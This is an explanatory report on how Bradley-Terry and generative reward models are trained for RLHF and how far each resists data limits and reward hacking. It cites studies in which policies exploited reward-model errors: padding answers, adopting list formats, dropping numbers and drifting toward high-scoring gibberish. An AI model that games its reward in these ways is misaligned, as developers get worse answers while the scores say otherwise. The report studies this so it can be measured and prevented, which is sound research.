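# Generative and Bradley-Terry Reward Models: Sensitivity to Data and Vulnerability to Reward Hacking

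## How reward models are used to train language models

A reward model scores or compares a language model's answers, and developers use its output to train that language model. It replaces some human grading, because people cannot read every answer a language model produces during training. Developers collect a limited number of human judgements, such as which of two answers a person prefers, then train a reward model on them and use it to grade the rest. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all went through this kind of training.

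The two main kinds of reward model are Bradley-Terry and generative. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives an answer a single numerical score. A generative reward model is itself a language model and writes its judgment as text, often after some written reasoning. Researchers who work on generative reward models tend to think they depend less on large amounts of human data and are harder to exploit. Exploitation is the greater concern, because training pushes a language model towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

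### The pipeline, step by step

The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, into an assistant called InstructGPT, and much later work follows their recipe:

1. **A starting model.** A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on roughly 13,000 prompts in all.
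2. **Preference pairs.** For another 33,000 or so prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six preference pairs (two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one), and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. **A reward model.** The researchers took the model from step 1, removed the final layer that turns its computation into words, and put in a scalar head, a layer that outputs a single number. They then trained it to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher number.
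4. **Training the policy.** "Policy" is the term for the language model that is learning to earn reward. It began as a copy of the model from step 1 and wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring ones more likely.

It worked well. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

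The human preference data was noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another only about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into groups, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of a held-out group 69.6% of the time. A reward model therefore approximates the preferences of a particular set of people who do not fully agree with one another.

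Developers can repeat steps 2 to 4, using new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. In the InstructGPT work, most of the comparisons still used answers from the step 1 models, so the reward model was trained mostly on those answers but had to score answers from a policy that kept changing.

### The objective and its penalty

Step 4 does not simply maximise the score. The usual objective is

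J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where π is the policy, π₀ the starting model, x a prompt, y an answer that the policy wrote to it, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. The first term is the expected reward: the average score over many prompts and answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the start. KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute their probability. To compute it here, take an answer from the policy, divide the probability the policy gives it by the probability the starting model gives it, take the logarithm, and average over many answers. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

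The coefficient β controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a β of 0.05 for most of its runs. At that value, an answer that has become a thousand times more likely than it was under the starting model loses about 0.35 points of reward (0.05 times the natural logarithm of 1,000). The paper lowers β to 0.0325 for runs with a larger reward model of 70 billion parameters, on the view that a better reward model is harder to exploit and so allows a weaker penalty.

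*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one type of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. Without the penalty, according to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the policy can drift into text that scores very well but is low-quality or gibberish.

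Some researchers prefer a hard limit on KL divergence to a penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximises the policy's score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting policy below a fixed number, the divergence budget.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied β and found that a policy's true quality depended only on how far it had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty. Raising β had the same effect as stopping training earlier. They warned that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds, the penalty can limit the harm from over-optimizing the reward, but it doesn't improve the quality a policy reaches at a given distance from its starting point.

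### Best-of-N, PPO and GRPO

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't train the policy. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The divergence of the selected answers from the starting model is exactly ln N − (N − 1)/N nats. This is about 1.8 nats for N = 16, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000, so even a very large search stays fairly close to the starting model.

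Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. PPO makes tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in) more likely where the result was higher than that estimate and less likely where it was lower. It also limits the size of each update so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy too much.

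Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer competes with the others in its group. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

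Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.55 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up small differences. So when a policy generates four answers of about equal merit, a slight quirk in the reward model can determine which one training reinforces. This effect comes from the algorithm and occurs with either kind of reward model.

KL divergence from the starting model is a poor measure for comparing PPO and best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that PPO had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, because each PPO step builds on the last while best-of-N only searches around the starting model.

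### How a proxy goes wrong

A reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect measure on which the policy trains. The gold reward is a better measure that represents true quality, and the policy never trains on it. In practice, the gold reward would be the considered opinion of many people, which is too expensive to collect at every stage of training. Gao and colleagues therefore used a synthetic set-up, replacing the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model whose scores served as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then measure the gold reward as often as they liked while a policy trained on a proxy.

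The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The stage at which the two diverge is called overoptimization. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Part of the mechanism is statistical. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. Choosing the answers with the highest proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If the two vary equally, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. In this model the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. Since Gao and colleagues saw it fall, the errors of real reward models must be more harmful than this kind of noise. They may be systematic, and largest on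 answers that the policy only starts to write late in training.

Reward hacking is a related term with several definitions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal one, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true measure. The paper also showed that if any policy is allowed, raising the proxy can be guaranteed never to lower the true reward only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. There are exceptions when the set of policies is finite. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a policy is reward hacking once its true reward is lower than that of the model it started from. Work on language models often uses the term more loosely, as this report does, to mean earning a high proxy reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead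 of giving better answers. A policy can do this and still end up somewhat better than it began.

Answer length is a common example of reward hacking. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a language model against a reward model fitted to 19,600 human-labelled examples of long answers to open questions. The average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, they grouped answers of similar length and compared scores before and after training within each group. Only 2% of the gain remained in this comparison, and the rest came from longer answers.

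They then dropped the reward model and rewarded only length, up to a target. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may also favor long answers. On two other datasets, a larger share of the gain was unrelated to length (27% and 53%), so the question-answering case is an extreme one.

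Reward models learn to prefer longer answers from their training data. *RRM* (2024) found that the preferred answer was the longer one in around 60% of its training pairs, and that imbalance is enough for a reward model to learn "longer is better" as a shortcut. The preference is partly justified because, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, people often want the more detailed answer, and some ask for it. It becomes a problem when the policy keeps adding words that don't help the reader.

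### Coverage, and why a KL limit does not guarantee it

A reward model is most reliable on answers similar to those it was trained on. Coverage is how well the compared answers in the training data represent the answers the policy will later produce. Prompts or answers unlike those in the reward model's training data are called out-of-distribution.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defines coverage using the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the model that supplied the comparisons. If the largest ratio across all prompts and answers is small, any answer the policy is likely to write also had a reasonable chance of appearing in the comparisons. A very large ratio means the policy is far more likely to write some answers than that model was, and the reward model's scores for those answers are little more than guesses.

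Song and colleagues show that staying within a KL budget does not keep this ratio small. If the starting model writes an answer once in a billion attempts and the policy writes it once in a hundred, the ratio is ten million, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats, less than that from picking the better of two samples. A policy can therefore stay close to the starting model on average and still regularly write an answer that the starting model almost never would.

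### The claim and its three premises

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, put the case for generative reward models in a form that is convenient to test. Their paper proposes a way of training such models to reason at length. Its abstract charges Bradley-Terry reward models with "sensitivity to data size and coverage, as well as vulnerability to reward hacking" and offers generative ones as "a more robust alternative". The word "robust" has to carry three separate premises:

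- **Data.** Generative reward models need fewer preference pairs to reach a given accuracy.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** They judge out-of-distribution prompts and answers more accurately.
- **Exploitation.** A policy in training finds it harder to earn reward from their errors.

Hong and colleagues state the premises about data and unfamiliar inputs explicitly and cite earlier work for them. The premise about exploitation rests on the contrast in the abstract. In their introduction, they list scarce data and distribution shift as the things generative reward models are robust to.

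Resistance to exploitation does not follow from the other two premises. Accuracy is averaged over answers the policy did not choose, whereas optimization steers the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. For example, a reward model might be right on all but one answer in a thousand, a bad one to which it gives a top score. On randomly drawn pairs, this flaw would lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little for a benchmark to detect. Yet best-of-N selection with N = 1,000 would have at least one such answer to choose from 63% of the time, and would choose it. PPO or GRPO would go further and train the policy to produce such answers. Learning from little data or staying accurate on new topics does not show where a reward model's remaining errors lie or how easily a policy can reach them.

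Better accuracy probably helps when everything else stays the same. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are also equally robust to optimisation. But all the reward models they tested had a scalar head. A generative reward model that reasons before its verdict conditions that reasoning on the policy's answer, which may let the answer influence the verdict in ways that it could not with a scalar head.

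*Think-RM* compares generative and Bradley-Terry reward models built on the same 8-billion-parameter base model and trained on the same data. It measures their accuracy on preference benchmarks and how often a judge prefers the final policies' answers to a competing model's. These results are evidence about the effects of data and unfamiliar inputs. A test of reward hacking, however, has to track a policy as it optimises against each kind of reward model and measure its progress with a gold reward not used in training.

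## How a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from comparisons

Bradley-Terry reward models are named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who in 1952 published a method for ranking things from paired comparisons. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same model in the 1920s as a way to score tournaments, and chess's Elo ratings use an equivalent formula. The model assumes that each player has a hidden strength and that game results are noisy evidence of it. In a reward model, the players are answers, and a game is one person's choice between two of them.

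### The formula and the loss

Give every answer a positive strength p. The model sets the probability that answer A beats answer B at p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as p = e^r, where the score r can be any number, this becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives almost 1.

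Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one preference pair, with r_w the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_w − r_l)

The gradient of this loss with respect to the score gap is σ(r_w − r_l) − 1. Its magnitude is the probability the model assigns to the losing response being preferred, and it determines how strongly training pushes the two scores apart.

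| Preferred answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| 102 | 101 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it. A badly misranked pair has a large effect on training, and a pair has little further effect once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin.

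If many people judge the same pair and 73% prefer A, the loss is lowest at a reward gap of about 1, so the gap reflects how much people agree. Most pairs have only one label, though, and the loss on a single label keeps falling as the gap grows.

### From text to a score

The scores come from a language model with a scalar head. The network takes in the prompt and the answer and produces a list of numbers, h, that represents them. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often use the network's output at the token that marks the end of the answer as h. The head multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, then sums the results and a constant to get the score r = w·h + b. The constant b cancels in the difference between two scores, so the comparisons never train it.

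The size of an update also depends on how differently the network represents the two answers. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) showed that the gradient for the head's weights is the error term from the table multiplied by the difference between the two representations. Two programs that are identical except for one logical error have very similar representations, so misranking them produces a much weaker update than an equally bad misranking of a pair in which the preferred answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected answer complies. On RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients of any category. Weighting each pair by the inverse of the distance between its representations raised performance on that category by more than 5% in some runs. Bradley-Terry reward models may therefore struggle with subtle errors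 partly because of a correctable feature of the loss.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Many different reward models fit the same comparisons equally well, and the simplest way they can differ is by a constant for each prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the loss, even if the constant differs between prompts. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a higher score doesn't show that one prompt received a better answer than another.

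This freedom is mostly harmless. Best-of-N and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant drops out. In PPO, the constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it adds variation that the critic has to learn. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) describes a remedy from earlier work, which is to subtract the score of a fixed answer to the same prompt, such as one written by a person. The difference is the logarithm of the odds that the new answer beats the fixed one.

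The scores of out-of-distribution answers are a more serious gap, because the loss contains only the scores of answers that somebody compared.

The comparisons may also fail to show which feature explains a preference. Suppose that in every training pair the preferred answer is both correct and longer. One scorer gives 3 points for correctness and ignores length, while another gives 3 points to the longer answer and ignores correctness. Both assign every recorded choice a probability of 0.95, so they have the same loss. They also have the same accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, and collecting more such pairs would not separate them. If a policy then starts to write long wrong answers, the second scorer gives those answers 3 points and the first gives them none.

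Developers could separate length from correctness beforehand by including pairs that set a short correct answer against a long wrong one, provided they anticipate that the model might confuse the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes a related case in which every rejected answer is obviously bad, so the model may learn crude preferences about format or refusal but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

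### Reward models that agree until the policy moves

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured how much this freedom matters. Their models are small by current standards, but few later experiments isolate the effect so cleanly. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

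The 25 reward models performed almost identically on data similar to their training data. For summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy at the largest size averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs were each used to select the best of 16 answers, they selected different ones more than half the time. Training a policy with reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Using larger reward models did not eliminate it. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more with one another, which suggests that much of the difference between equally accurate reward models is determined before preference training begins.

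One remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues combined five and tested them with best-of-N selection on the Reddit task. The chosen summaries beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When the researchers instead used a language model not trained on those preferences as the judge, they found more reward hacking.

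Ensembles reduced the problem without ending it, because on some answers all five members were wrong in the same direction:

- Policies trained to be helpful assistants began to write lists. About 8% of preferred answers in the data had that format, and so did about 8% of rejected ones. After training, the share reached roughly half.
- Policies trained on the Reddit task wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the post.
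- Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers in them, which leaves less to get wrong.

The preference for lists is hard to attribute to the annotators, since lists were equally common among the answers they chose and those they rejected. It seems to have come from how the reward models extrapolated. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an error only if the members extrapolate differently.

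### Why one comparison per answer can be enough

It is not obvious why the Bradley-Terry method works for reward models, given how few comparisons they learn from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, where the Bradley-Terry model has ample data. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models, had ranked 130 models from more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 contests per model. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model's training data typically has only N/2 comparisons for N answers, because each answer is compared with one other answer, once.

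A reward model computes an answer's score from features of the text, so each comparison also informs the scores of other answers with similar features. Sports statisticians do the same when they predict a new team's strength from its line-up or budget. If the model instead fitted a separate score for each answer, data this sparse would be useless, because each winner's score would drift towards infinity and a new answer would have no score.

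Sun and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a model converges on the true reward, up to an additive constant, as comparisons accumulate. The true reward must be a smooth function of the network's representation of the text, large quality gaps between the compared answers must not be too common, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. The theorem justifies the approach in principle but guarantees little at realistic data sizes. The main term in the error bound shrinks as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the number of dimensions in the representation, and s is larger for smoother rewards. With s = 4 and d = 2,000, doubling the data shrinks that term by less than 0.2%. Real reward models learn much faster than this, presumably because preferences depend on far fewer than 2,000 independent features, so measured laws relating data size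 to reward are a better guide than the bound.

The guarantee also holds only on average, over answers like those in the comparisons. It is consistent with everything Eisenstein and colleagues found, and it does not distinguish the model that scores correctness from the one that scores length.

According to the same paper, the formula assumes that every answer has a fixed true value. It also assumes that each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each of the two answers and picks the one with the higher total, and that the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution would give a slightly different formula, the Thurstone model. Nothing about human judgement favours the logistic version, which is popular partly because it is mathematically convenient.

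### Is preserving the order enough?

Sun and colleagues also argue that the Bradley-Terry form is unnecessary because a reward model used to pick good answers only has to rank them correctly. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would therefore work. They instead label each answer "won" or "lost", train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from that answer alone, and use the classifier's output as the score.

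They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models in place of human annotators and testing how well each trained model picked the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as the labels became noisier, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human data is probably noisier than that. If two labellers err independently and equally often, the 73% agreement in the InstructGPT data implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time.

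The argument from order holds for best-of-N selection, which uses only the ranking. It is weaker for PPO, which maximises average reward. Suppose one reward model scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a second scores them 1, 2 and 30. A policy that always writes the middle answer averages 2 under both models. A policy that writes the best and worst answers equally often also averages 2 under the first model, but it averages 15.5 under the second, although both models rank the answers in the same order.

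Scores can also be too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a reward model that ranks answers perfectly can train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a less accurate reward model that spread its scores more widely sometimes produced a better policy. The size of the gaps between scores therefore matters in reinforcement learning, and a likelihood that ties those gaps to how strongly people agree has some value beyond ranking.

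### Three things under one name

People who criticise "Bradley-Terry reward models" may have any of three design choices in mind:

- a preference likelihood, which fits score differences to recorded choices through the logistic function;
- a scalar architecture, which reads one answer at a time and outputs one number;
- judgement without written reasoning, in which the score comes straight from the network's internal representation.

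These choices usually go together, but developers can separate them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains scalar scores with both the Bradley-Terry likelihood and a squared-error loss on ratings of single answers. Mahan and colleagues train generative models on preference pairs, one version with reasoning and one that outputs its verdict immediately.

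*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for practitioners, lists five limitations of the Bradley-Terry loss, but only the first, the lack of an outcome for ties, comes from the loss itself. Three others come from the scalar architecture, which reduces all qualities to one number, ignores which alternatives were available, and makes preferences transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. The fifth, a bias towards long answers, comes largely from the data.

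Transitivity can fail even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found that Bradley-Terry models did no better than random guessing on cyclic preferences. Their own model kept the logistic function but gave each answer a vector instead of a single number, and it predicted such preferences almost perfectly. In two dimensions, for example, the answers can sit a third of a turn apart on a circle, with each one beating the next.

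A reward model can also avoid the transitivity constraint by reading both answers together, with or without written reasoning. This has drawbacks, as Zhang and colleagues note. Ranking 16 answers takes 120 comparisons instead of 16 scores, and the result can depend on which answer comes first. A generative model that grades answers one at a time is still bound by transitivity, because its grades are also numbers and so have an order.

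*Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises the Bradley-Terry model for being sensitive to noisy data and generalising poorly. The sensitivity to noise does seem to come partly from the model's likelihood, because the classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested were less affected by wrong labels. Like Bradley-Terry reward models, those classifiers scored one answer at a time without reasoning.

Poor generalisation and reward hacking are harder to attribute to a single design choice. The factuality models that Eisenstein and colleagues used were trained on labels for single examples, without a preference likelihood, and policies still exploited them. Correctness and length are confounded in the data, so a generative model trained on the same pairs could also confuse them. Written reasoning might help a model judge by correctness, for instance by checking a calculation. But comparing a standard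 Bradley-Terry model with a generative one that reasons about two answers side by side changes all three design choices at once, so a better result for the generative model would not show which change was responsible.

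## How the number and spread of comparisons limit the reward

Hong and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry reward models are sensitive to data size and coverage. Other researchers have measured how much true quality a policy can gain from a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons, and what goes wrong when the comparisons leave out important answers. Nearly all of this work uses scalar reward models, but some of the limits would apply to any judge that learned only from comparisons.

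### The first measurements of data size

The earliest careful measurements come from Gao and colleagues. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence between a policy and its starting point, and found that two short formulas fit the gain in gold reward, R:

- best-of-N selection: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Under the best-of-N formula the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), so halving β doubles the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results up to N = 1,000, then found that it also fit results up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model.

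Both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. With reward models of 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a simple curve. Gao and colleagues wrote that the dependence on the number of comparisons was "not as cleanly described" as the dependence on model size, and they gave no formula for it.

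With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger models improved faster beyond that point but didn't need many fewer comparisons to reach it, although other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this last result. Training for four passes over the same comparisons gave no higher gold reward than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much higher one.

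Gao and colleagues blamed the eventual fall in gold reward mainly on out-of-distribution answers. Developers can counter this by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. According to the reinforcement learning formula, splitting a training run into k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold reward. This assumes that α and β stay constant between rounds and that the distances d add up, neither of which Gao and colleagues tested over several rounds.

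### A ceiling set by comparisons and divergence

In 2026, Aouad and colleagues argued that with M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the gold reward can rise above that of the starting policy by an amount that grows like √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K therefore sets the limit.

Their derivation uses a simplified world. Every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all answers relevant, so p stands for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. The starting policy picks among the relevant answers with no knowledge of their rewards, while the trained policy can use the comparisons. Its gain is then at most

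σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

K limits the gain because very good answers are rare. In a normal distribution, an answer z standard deviations above the mean has a probability of very roughly e^(−z²/2). A policy that routinely writes such answers has multiplied their probability by about e^(z²/2), which requires about z²/2 nats of divergence. A divergence of K nats therefore allows an improvement of about √(2K) standard deviations. The formal proof reaches the same result by showing that the gain cannot exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, then choosing the t that minimizes this bound.

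M limits the reward by limiting how many answers are compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, because the rewards are independent, carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore gain only by choosing among the compared answers, of which at most about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. Even if the exact reward of each were known, the policy could do no better than choose the best one. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

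Aouad and colleagues also gave a method that gets within a factor of √2 of the ceiling when the divergence budget is large. It selects about √(2M) answers, compares every pair of them, and has the policy take the top-ranked relevant answer that the budget allows. The method also works with noisy labels if the answers are ranked by their share of wins, but it then needs more comparisons to average out the noise.

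The logarithm makes extra comparisons a slow way to raise the ceiling. This table gives the ceiling in standard deviations of the gold reward, assuming that K is large enough not to matter:

| Overlap between prompts (p) | 3,000 comparisons | 300,000 comparisons | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.16 | 24% |
| 0.01 | 2.87 | 4.17 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 1.97 | 3.58 | 81% |

With full overlap between prompts, a hundred times as many comparisons raise the limit on the reward by about a quarter. When comparisons carry over poorly from one prompt to another, extra data matters more, but the limit is lower at every dataset size.

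The formula also implies that the divergence budget should grow in step with ln(pM). With full overlap, the budget is about 8.7 nats for 3,000 comparisons, equivalent to picking the best of about 16,000 answers, and about 13.3 nats for 300,000 comparisons, equivalent to picking the best of about 1.6 million. A smaller budget leaves some of the available improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

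### How well the law fits

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They took 1,000 prompts written by Chatbot Arena users, generated 600 answers to each, and paired the answers into 300 comparisons per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any N.

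For the smallest proxies, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Reward therefore grows far more slowly than the amount of data, much as the theory predicts.

The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation for the same proxies, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two curves. The square root fit significantly better for the two larger sizes when labels were noise-free. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold reward, the fit dropped to around 95% or 96%, and plain log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxies. Each fit used ten trained models and two free parameters, so it tests the shape of the curve but provides little evidence about its height.

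Aouad and colleagues enlarged the training set by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the sets range from two prompts to 1,000. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied ones. The researchers also found each peak by looking at the gold reward. A developer doesn't have the gold reward, so might stop too early or too late and get less than the peak.

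The results also don't match the theory at full overlap. Best-of-8,192 uses only about 8 nats, so if p were 1, comparisons beyond roughly the first 1,500 should have made no difference, but the peak reward kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. Either p was below about 0.005 in practice, or the proxies learned much less from their comparisons than the theory allows. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylised quantity, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

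They trained no policy in these experiments and leave that, along with human preferences, to future work. Besides best-of-N, they reweighted the sampled answers to imitate the best policy under a KL penalty, with similar results.

### What a judge would need to beat the ceiling

Aouad and colleagues' proof of the ceiling does not restrict how the proxy learns or how the policy uses the comparisons. Replacing a Bradley-Terry model with a generative one would therefore not raise the ceiling if both had only the information in the comparisons. A judge can beat the ceiling only with knowledge from elsewhere, and for a language model the obvious source is pretraining. For example, a judge that can already do arithmetic can tell which of two sums is right without seeing any preference pairs. These points about generative models are an inference from the proof's assumptions, and Aouad and colleagues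 tested only scalar models.

Scalar reward models also have outside knowledge, because they start from pretrained language models. In the simplified world, comparisons give no information about answers they don't include, but in the experiment, scalar models ranked thousands of new answers to new prompts well enough to improve the gold reward. They must have relied on features shared between answers, and pretraining presumably supplied many of those. Any advantage for generative models would then have to come from using pretrained knowledge better.

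The theory doesn't explain why the gold reward falls, either. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at the average reward consistent with the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets an average score. With such a proxy, every gain in proxy reward brings an equal gain in gold reward on average, so optimising harder can make the gold reward level off but never fall. Real reward models extrapolate, and sometimes give very high scores to answers unlike any in their training data.

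### Why many comparisons can still give a bad policy

Confident extrapolation can ruin a policy even when comparisons are plentiful, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved. They assumed that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that training estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, the standard Bradley-Terry method. Their counterexample has four answers. The features are abstract in the proof, but it is easier to follow if one stands for an unsupported claim, with a true weight of −1, and the other for a worked example, with a true weight of 0.1:

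| Answer | Unsupported claim | Worked example | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1.0 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

Suppose annotators compare A with B thousands of times and B with C only once. The comparisons of A with B give a precise estimate of the value of a worked example, but they don't show how much the unsupported claim should lower the reward, because both answers contain it. Only the comparison of B with C shows this, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, the annotator has a 27% chance of preferring B, the worse answer.

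When that happens, maximum likelihood gives unsupported claims a positive weight. A policy that follows the estimate will usually write answer A, which is one point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B don't help. Zhu and colleagues proved that the expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many there are.

Their remedy is a pessimistic estimate, which scores each answer at the lowest value reasonably consistent with the data. The uncertainty about worked examples shrinks as comparisons accumulate, while the uncertainty about unsupported claims stays large. A's score therefore drops a lot, D's drops very little, and the policy chooses D. The policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. This holds even though no comparison included D, because the data covers the one feature that matters for judging it.

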